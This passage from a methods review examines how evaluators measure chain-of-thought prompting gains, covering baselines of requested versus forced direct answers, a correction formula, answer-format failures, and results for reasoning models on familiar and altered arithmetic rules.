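(For HotpotQA, the forced limit was 64 tokens, and the table counts an answer as long only if it exceeded that limit.) On all 398 MATH-500 problems, the model gained 2.7 points over its requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points over its forced ones (12.5 to 19.5). The first figure understates how much written reasoning helps this model, because the model had already written long answers to 79% of the problems when told not to show any working.

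### Correcting for the unasked reasoning

If an evaluator has only forced answers, a simple formula can estimate what the gain over requested answers would have been. Let w be the share of long requested answers, S the accuracy with the step-by-step prompt, F the accuracy of forced answers and R the accuracy of requested ones. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as step-by-step answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

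R = wS + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from S gives

S − R = (1 − w)(S − F).

For Qwen4-Max on the full MATH-500 set, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. It shrinks losses in the same way as gains. For example, GPT-4o's 23-point loss on the artificial grammar task was measured against a requested baseline, so the loss against forced answers could be larger.

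To test the correction, Ariel and colleagues ranked the two models in every pair by their gains over their own requested answers. On MATH-500, the uncorrected gain over forced answers put 84 of the 406 pairs in the wrong order, and the correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the scoring also accepted right answers in the wrong format. On HotpotQA, it didn't help. Many answers there are long names, so a long reply was usually a long answer, and only 20% of the long replies contained any reasoning. The step-by-step prompt also added a median of only 0.7 points over forced answers on this test, so tiny differences were enough to change the order.

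The formula's assumptions are rough even in mathematics, where the long answers on MATH-500 were about 9 points less accurate than step-by-step ones. Forcing can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to length. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in the panel, wrote long requested answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet it scored 50.7% when the evaluators began its reply and 36.2% when they didn't. Correcting for w would leave nearly all of that difference unexplained.

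### Which models appear to gain more

Switching baselines changed which model gained more in 20% of the panel's model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Chance variation between prompts can't account for this, because switching between two random templates with the same baseline changed the order of only 4% to 8% of pairs. On MATH-500, the two models' gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines in 314 pairs, yet 50 of these pairs still changed order. The larger models were no more consistent, with 9 reversals in 45 comparisons across the three main tests.

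The claim by Kojima and colleagues that larger models gain more from the prompt may well be true of the older models they tested, but in newer ones it depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues checked it in eight series of models, each from one developer and one generation. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain rose with size in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced ones.

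The baseline also changed whether another method seemed to help or hurt. On GSM8K, showing the models five example problems with answers but no reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for requested answers and raised it by 2.9 points for forced ones. The examples also cut the share of long requested answers from 44% to 4%. They may have taught the models something useful, but for requested answers, the loss of unprompted reasoning had a larger effect.

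A mismatched baseline can lead a team to use written reasoning with the wrong models. Suppose the team can use it with only a third of its models and will ask the rest for the answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing that third by gains over forced answers yielded 13 fewer points per chosen model than choosing by gains over requested answers.

### What this means for altered rules

In the eleven-task experiment, Wu and colleagues' baseline prompts left out "Let's think step by step" and gave instructions about the form of the answer. These instructions were less strict than a request for a direct answer.

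| Task | Instruction about the answer |
|---|---|
| Addition and logic | End the response with the result |
| Program execution | End the response with the final output in a code block |
| Syntax | Show the verb and subject after a set prefix |
| Guitar, ukulele and melody | Choose one final answer and start it with "ANSWER:" |
| Chess | Answer "yes" or "no" |
| SET | Name the missing card in a set format |
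| Spatial | Fill in a layout of the room in JSON, a strict data format |
| Drawing | Write the code and put everything together at the end |

None of these instructions forbids working, and "end the response with" nearly implies that some should come before the answer. Among the main tasks, only program writing had a stricter instruction, to output only the code, and Wu and colleagues never ran that task with the step-by-step prompt. Their baseline is therefore closest to the request with no instruction about working, which produced long answers to essentially every GSM8K question. The models of 2023 may have behaved differently. Wu and colleagues published the models' replies for every task except logic, so one could check this by counting the long replies, without new runs.

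Unprompted reasoning would matter most if it were more common under one set of rules than the other, and there is some reason to expect this. Ariel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty for a model as the percentage of other models' forced answers that were wrong. On both mathematics tests, the odds that the model answered at length were 1.11 times as high for each 10-point increase in difficulty. Altered tasks are usually harder, so their direct answers may contain more reasoning, and the measured gain under altered rules may be too low.

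This is an inference, since neither study measured unasked reasoning under altered rules. To illustrate the possible size of the effect, suppose written steps add 30 points over forced answers under both sets of rules, and the model writes long direct answers to 40% of the default questions. If the altered questions are 50 points harder, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of 1.11⁵, or about 1.7, which raises the share to 53%. By the formula above, the measured gain would be 18 points under default rules and 14 under altered ones, even though the steps helped equally under both.

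The direction is also uncertain. The effect of difficulty comes from comparing questions within the same test, whereas altering a rule also changes the text of the prompt. Changing a single sentence greatly changed the share of long answers. A model might also respond to a confusing rule with a short guess.

Two of GPT-4's results should survive a change of baseline. In chess, its accuracy with the step-by-step prompt was 53.6% under the altered rule, where guessing gets 50%. Unless forced answers did worse than guessing, the altered-rule gain can't exceed about 4 points, compared with a default gain of 14. In the spatial task, the corresponding limit is about 9 points, against a default gain of 19. Reasoning in the direct answers could have hidden some of the default gain as well, which would make the contrast stronger. (This assumes that forcing an answer wouldn't have raised GPT-4's default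 accuracy, as it did for one of the Qwen models.)

The result on SET is less secure. GPT-4 got every default question right without the chain-of-thought prompt, so the prompt could not raise its accuracy. If it reached that score by comparing the cards in writing, a baseline that forced it to answer without written reasoning would reveal a gain under the default rules that is missing from the published figures. The perfect score on base-10 addition is less suspect, because Wu and colleagues note that even GPT-3 was nearly perfect on two-digit sums.

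### Ceilings and odds

When a score is already near 100%, no prompt can raise it by many percentage points. On the logic task, GPT-4 answered 81 questions under each set of rules. The step-by-step prompt raised the number of right answers from 76 to 80 with ordinary premises and from 60 to 67 with premises altered to contradict common sense. The gain in percentage points is larger with the altered premises, at 8.6 against 4.9. But the prompt removed a larger share of the errors with ordinary premises (four of 5) than with altered ones (7 of 21).

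The odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer with and without the prompt:

odds ratio = (right with prompt / wrong with prompt) ÷ (right without / wrong without).

The odds ratio for the default questions is (80/1) ÷ (76/5), or about 5.3. For the altered questions, it is (67/14) ÷ (60/21), or about 1.7. On this scale, the prompt helped more under the default rules.

Points are better for estimating how many more questions the model will get right, while odds are better for comparing effects from different starting levels. Moving from 94% to 99% removes most of the remaining errors, but moving from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth. However, odds become very unstable as accuracy nears 100%. If the model had answered 78 default questions correctly instead of 80, the default odds ratio would be 1.7, the same as for the altered questions. Treating the runs as independent, the 95% intervals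 are about 0.6 to 46 for the default questions and 0.8 to 3.6 for the altered ones. Both intervals include 1, which means no effect, so the logic results don't show which gain is larger on either scale.

For GPT-4, logic is the only task where the choice of scale changes whether the gain is larger under the default or the altered rules. In the other tasks, odds calculated from the average scores show the larger gain under the same rules, except in SET, where perfect default scores leave the odds ratio undefined. Harder default questions would avoid this problem in SET. For instance, an evaluator could ask the model to find two missing cards and aim for direct-answer scores that are similar under both rules and well away from 0% and 100%.

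### Right answers in the wrong format

A scoring program can only give credit for an answer that it can read, so

measured accuracy = share of replies it can read × accuracy among those replies.

A prompt can change either factor. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the spatial reasoning of 13 models using written descriptions of household scenes. The most demanding tasks required the models to list the objects and their relations in JSON, where one misplaced bracket can make the whole reply unreadable. Prompting for reasoning lowered the first factor, here the share of valid JSON, in 11 of the 13 models. Mistral-7B fared worst, falling from 70.4% to 7.3%.

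A drop like that can hide any improvement in reasoning. Even if reasoning had raised accuracy on readable replies from 40% to 80%, measured accuracy would have fallen from 28% to 6%. Pan and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning left too few tokens for the JSON. If so, a higher token limit or a separate call for the final answer, like the one Kojima and colleagues used, should recover much of the loss.

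In the table of results, reasoning lowered scores on the tasks that required JSON for 8 of 12 models, by up to 21.6 points, and raised them slightly for the other four. The text gives a loss of 14 to 27 points for most open-weight models, which doesn't match the table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the two models whose JSON improved slightly, gained 5.3 points on these tasks. Format doesn't explain every loss from reasoning, since Qwen2.5-7B lost 15.6 points on questions about viewpoint but gained 1.1 on the tasks that required JSON.

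Format failures can also inflate a gain if they are more common in direct answers. In experiments by Ariel and colleagues, a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters usually gave its direct answer as a bare number, without the box that the prompt required. Under strict scoring, 81% of its direct answers on GSM8K were unreadable, and the gain was 85.4 points. The gain fell to 56.8 points when bare numbers were also accepted. Measured against forced answers, it was 45.8 points.

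The spatial task in the eleven-task experiment also required JSON, but that probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 lost accuracy there with the step-by-step prompt. The comprehension check came from the same JSON reply, and GPT-4 gave the altered directions correctly every time, so the replies must have been largely readable. Invalid output is a bigger concern for GPT-3.5's drawings. Wu and colleagues report that 99% of its programs for upright objects had valid code, but only 62% to 75% of those for turned or flipped objects did. Some of its rule gap therefore comes from invalid code, and not necessarily from a failure to imagine the object turned.

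### What a report of a gain should state

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A team that will ask its models for only the answer should measure gains against that request. A forced answer is usually a better baseline for explaining what written steps do, because it leaves almost no room for reasoning, but evaluators should check whether forcing changes the model's answers. Ariel and colleagues recommend that teams unsure of their purpose use each baseline for half of the questions in a pilot test, which requires no extra runs.

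They also ask researchers to say how they obtained the direct answer and how often it was long. A comparison of default and altered rules needs these details for both sets of rules, along with a few others:

- the full wording of each prompt, the token limit, and how many templates the researchers tried
- the share of long direct answers under each set of rules, with a sample read to see whether they contain reasoning
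- the number of right answers and the number of questions for all four accuracies, so that readers can work out both points and odds
- the share of replies in each condition that the scoring program could not read or the token limit cut off
- the accuracy expected from guessing, which limits how much of a low score a better baseline could explain

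## Whether the prompt still matters for models that reason unasked

For the models of 2022 and 2023, the step-by-step prompt could determine whether the model wrote any reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before nearly every answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes two common stages of this training. The model first learns to reproduce examples that consist of a problem, a chain of reasoning and an answer. It then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning makes chains that lead to correct answers more likely.

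Adding "Let's think step by step" to such a model's prompt therefore tests instead how an instruction to reason affects a model that is already reasoning. According to the correction for unasked reasoning, the measured gain shrinks to zero when every direct answer already contains reasoning, even if the written steps help a lot. Evaluators could once switch the reasoning off, but Ariel and colleagues note that this is no longer possible with flagship models.

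### Gains on difficult science questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested five non-reasoning models and three reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with each of two prompts. One was "Think step by step." The baseline prompt told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking.

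| Model | Type | Gain in average accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | +4.4 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

The other two ordinary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gained more than GPT-4o mini but less than Claude. GPT-4o mini's gain was not statistically significant.

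The prompt added 10 to 20 seconds per request for the reasoning models, an increase of 20% to 80%, and 5 to 15 seconds for the ordinary models, an increase of 35% to 600%. The reasoning models' "direct" answers must therefore have taken at least 12 seconds, far longer than a model needs to write a single letter, so these models evidently still reasoned first when asked to answer directly.

Repeating each question 25 times also showed how consistent the answers were. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy rose with the prompt, but the share of questions it got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 percentage points, or about 34 questions. Claude's share rose by 10.1 points, and GPT-4o's did not change significantly. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share fell by 13.1 points.

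Average accuracy and perfect accuracy can move in opposite directions because the second is so strict. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right, and the prompt causes it to slip once in 50 attempts. Its average on that question falls by only 2 points, but its chance of 25 right answers in a row falls from 100% to

0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps on difficult questions but introduces occasional errors on easy ones. A few larger gains on the difficult questions can outweigh those losses in average accuracy.

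Meincke and colleagues also tried a third condition, with no instruction about reasoning and no required answer format. Many of the ordinary models then wrote out steps anyway, and asking these models for steps had little further effect. Part of the gain in the table therefore reflects the accuracy a model loses when told not to reason. For ordinary models, the researchers advise weighing the prompt's modest benefit against the extra time it takes. For reasoning models, they advise not expecting much from it.

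### Small gains and worked examples in mathematics

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the more natural baseline of no instruction. They gave three models the GSM8K word problems, either alone or with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply. None of the three is a reasoning model in the sense used here, although Mathstral had special training in multi-step mathematics. The last column gives each model's best score with worked examples from the GSM8K training set.

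| Model | Problem alone, % | Step-by-step prompt, % | Worked examples, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The prompt raised accuracy by 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen, and by 14.1 points for Llama. With about 1,300 test problems, each 2.3-point gain has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points, so either could be due to chance, though both models improved.

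One of Llama's replies suggests why it still needed the prompt. It opened with the answer 16 liters, worked out the correct figure of 15 a few sentences later, and then returned to 16. Steps written after an answer cannot influence it, so a model can write plenty of reasoning and get little from it. The prompt may have helped Llama partly by putting the steps first. (Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to bring out the contrast with Mathstral, which solved it, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.)

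Worked examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to distraction, because the model has to copy the examples' style and answer format while solving the problem. They claim a similar loss for Qwen, with at most 83.4% correct, but their table includes scores up to 87.6%, only 1 point below the baseline. Llama gained 13 points from the examples, so Mathstral is the only one of the three models with a clear loss.

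The style of the examples seems to matter. When the examples were solutions each model wrote itself with the step-by-step prompt, the best scores were 85.5% for Mathstral, 91.6% for Qwen and 84.4% for Llama. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also finds that better examples bring recent models limited or no improvement over a prompt without examples. This is a large change from 2022, when worked examples beat the general instruction on the same test.

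Pushkin and colleagues expect the step-by-step prompt to lose its remaining value as models improve, but results from other tests are mixed. *QuantumBench* (2025) tested the prompt on quantum science problems with ten models that lack built-in reasoning. Some of the strongest, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-chat-latest, gained the most, while many weaker models barely improved. In the household-scene tests by Pan and colleagues, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% on questions about viewpoint but lowered the scores of GPT-4o and several other models. A model's general strength is evidently a poor predictor of how much the prompt helps. The gain probably depends more on whether the model would have reasoned about that particular task without the prompt, and whether it can use the steps.

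Researchers often keep the instruction even for reasoning models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), for example, starts its DeepSeek-R1 template with "Please reason step by step". A study that uses the instruction in every prompt can compare models or task rules, but it cannot measure the instruction's effect.

### Altered arithmetic in newer models

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, seem at first to show whether trained reasoning closes the rule gap that the prompt did not. They gave seven newer models 11 sets of "what if" questions, including the altered-base sums from Wu and colleagues and a programming task in which lists are numbered from 1. They scored the final answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's listed items that are correct with the share of all correct items that it lists.

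| Model | Altered-base sums, F1 | Altered programs, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 71.5 |
| o4-mini | 80.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 67.5 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 63.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.4 | 41.2 |

These scores probably don't reflect an inability to do the arithmetic. In 2023, GPT-4 solved between 87% and 99.9% of two-digit sums in each altered base when given sixteen worked examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro can probably do about as well. Two models without built-in reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-VL, also beat two models with it.

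The settings may explain this. Yang and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens and list a line break among the signals that end a reply. Either could cut off a long chain of reasoning, which would hurt reasoning models most. Their scoring of intermediate steps is also flawed. In their base-8 example, the expected steps are to convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert back, so a model that adds directly in base 8 would not match those steps.

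The programming task is a weaker test of altered rules than the original. In the example Yang and colleagues print, the program has the same output whether lists start at 0 or 1, so a model that ignored the new rule would still be right. Wu and colleagues had removed such cases from the original task.

A rule gap cannot be calculated from these results because Yang and colleagues did not ask the models to solve the same sums in base 10. They also tested a step-by-step prompt, which raised F1 for final answers by 2.0 to 5.0 points across four models and six sets of questions. However, none of the six sets covered arithmetic, and they tested the prompt's effect only on the altered scenarios.

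### Gaps that remain after reasoning training

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning and compared their scores with and without altered premises. The altered questions stated a premise that contradicted what the models had learned, and the right answer followed from that premise.

| Model size | Comparison questions, % | Altered premises, % | Gap, points |
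|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 74.8 | 41.2 | 33.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.2 | 36.0 | 28.2 |

In their written reasoning, the models tended to return to the remembered fact, much as the models in Jang and colleagues' study overrode changed conditions. This kind of training does not guarantee that a model will follow an altered rule. However, the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, and the models are small.

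Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* tested eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10. The numbers had 1 to 10 digits, and each model had 32 attempts at every problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but in base-7 multiplication the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems.

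That contrast changes both the base and the operation, so it overstates the effect of the base alone. Counting a problem as solved after one success in 32 attempts has the opposite fault, because it can hide a large gap. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt but 98% within 32. This is less impressive than it looks. If a model has an 8% chance of success on every attempt, its chance of at least one success in 32 is

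1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%.

Some longer problems also reached the limit of 10,240 tokens per attempt. Base-7 multiplication used 7,391 tokens on average, so the limit may have caused some failures by cutting answers off.

A model may be able to add in an unusual base and still not do so. Nguyen and colleagues gave sums in unusual bases to distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on the solutions of larger ones. They used the prompt from Wu and colleagues, which includes "Let's think step by step", and forced the reasoning to begin with a particular word. Starting with "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60% over the models' default behavior.

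Nguyen and colleagues give the example of 66 + 50 in base 7. By default, the 8-billion-parameter model added the columns directly, lost track of a digit and answered 116. When its reasoning began with "Okay", it added the columns, converted both numbers to base 10 as a check, and correctly answered 146. The researchers explain that the training data mixed direct solutions with ones that check and backtrack, without indicating when each was appropriate. The model therefore learned to choose between them from superficial cues such as the first word.

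The first explanation of the prompt is that it draws out a general ability, but the models had a better method for base 7 that the step-by-step instruction did not bring out. Longer reasoning was not always better, either. When asked for the capital of Greece, the smallest model answered "Athens" if its reasoning began with "The", but "Thessaloniki" after long, confused reasoning that began with "Okay".

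Some altered tasks have become too easy to reveal a gap. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of its simple number puzzles, whatever the base. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so reasoning training cannot fully explain this result. Similarly, o1 handled common and rare shifts in shift ciphers equally well until McCoy and colleagues made the sentences harder.

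Studies that vary the prompt and studies that vary the rules have so far mostly been separate:

| Study | What changes in the prompt or reasoning | Familiar rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | Step-by-step instruction | Yes | No |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Step-by-step instruction and worked examples | Yes | No |
| *Rethinking RL Evaluation* | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
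| *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, arithmetic | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, arithmetic | First word of the reasoning | No | Yes |

Comparing the prompt's effect under familiar and altered rules requires accuracy with and without the prompt under each set of rules. None of these studies reports all four figures, and no other study discussed here reports them for a current flagship model. Jang and colleagues came close with Qwen3-32B, but they varied the length of its reasoning, not the instruction.

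### Two readings of a small gain

A gain near zero could mean that training has enabled the model to do without written steps, or that the model depends on them as much as ever but writes them in the baseline too. To tell which is right, researchers have to test the model without the steps.

When they do, accuracy usually falls. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with and without its reasoning stage:

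| Test | With reasoning, % | Without, % | Average tokens, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.7 | 72.7 | 2,455 → 261 |
| MATH-500 | 83.8 | 68.6 | 5,445 → 1,411 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 15,214 → 6,614 |

Even without its reasoning stage, the model wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens, so forcing it to answer directly would probably have lowered its score further. Ariel and colleagues likewise found that the gain for their most accurate model, a commercial one with its reasoning switched off, was far larger when measured against forced direct answers than against requested ones.

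Accuracy in plain calculation can also depend on extended reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) finds that recent models add well with or without it, but do very poorly at multiplication and division with little or no reasoning. Scores on those two operations improved only when models could reason at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

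This evidence favors the second reading, at least for problems with many steps. Training has made writing the steps a habit, but models still do much of the computation in the text. However, a model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it has to answer without the steps, which would exaggerate how much it needs them. Simple addition is an exception, since models now do it well without written steps.

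If a model has learned to solve problems without written steps, it may have learned this mainly for familiar rules, because those dominate the training problems. It could then add directly in base 10 but still need written steps in base 9, so a small gain from the prompt on ordinary tasks would be no reason to expect a small gain under altered rules.

If a model already reasons without being asked, adding the prompt will produce a measured gain close to zero under both sets of rules, however much the reasoning helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answering without written steps is right 60% of the time in base 10 and 10% in base 9, and that written steps raise these scores to 95% and 70%. The steps add 35 points in base 10 and 60 in base 9, narrowing the gap between the bases from 50 points to 25. An evaluator who only adds "Let's think step by step" to a reasoning model's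 prompt would see no gain in either base and a 25-point gap with or without the phrase, and could wrongly conclude that written reasoning does not narrow the gap.

More specific instructions may still help a model that reasons unasked when the rules are altered. The distilled models reasoned with or without the forced "Okay", but it changed how they reasoned. Jang and colleagues' hints also recovered some of the accuracy that Qwen3-32B lost on altered competition problems. A natural next test would be to instruct a model to check each step against the stated rule, and to compare the effect under altered and familiar rules.
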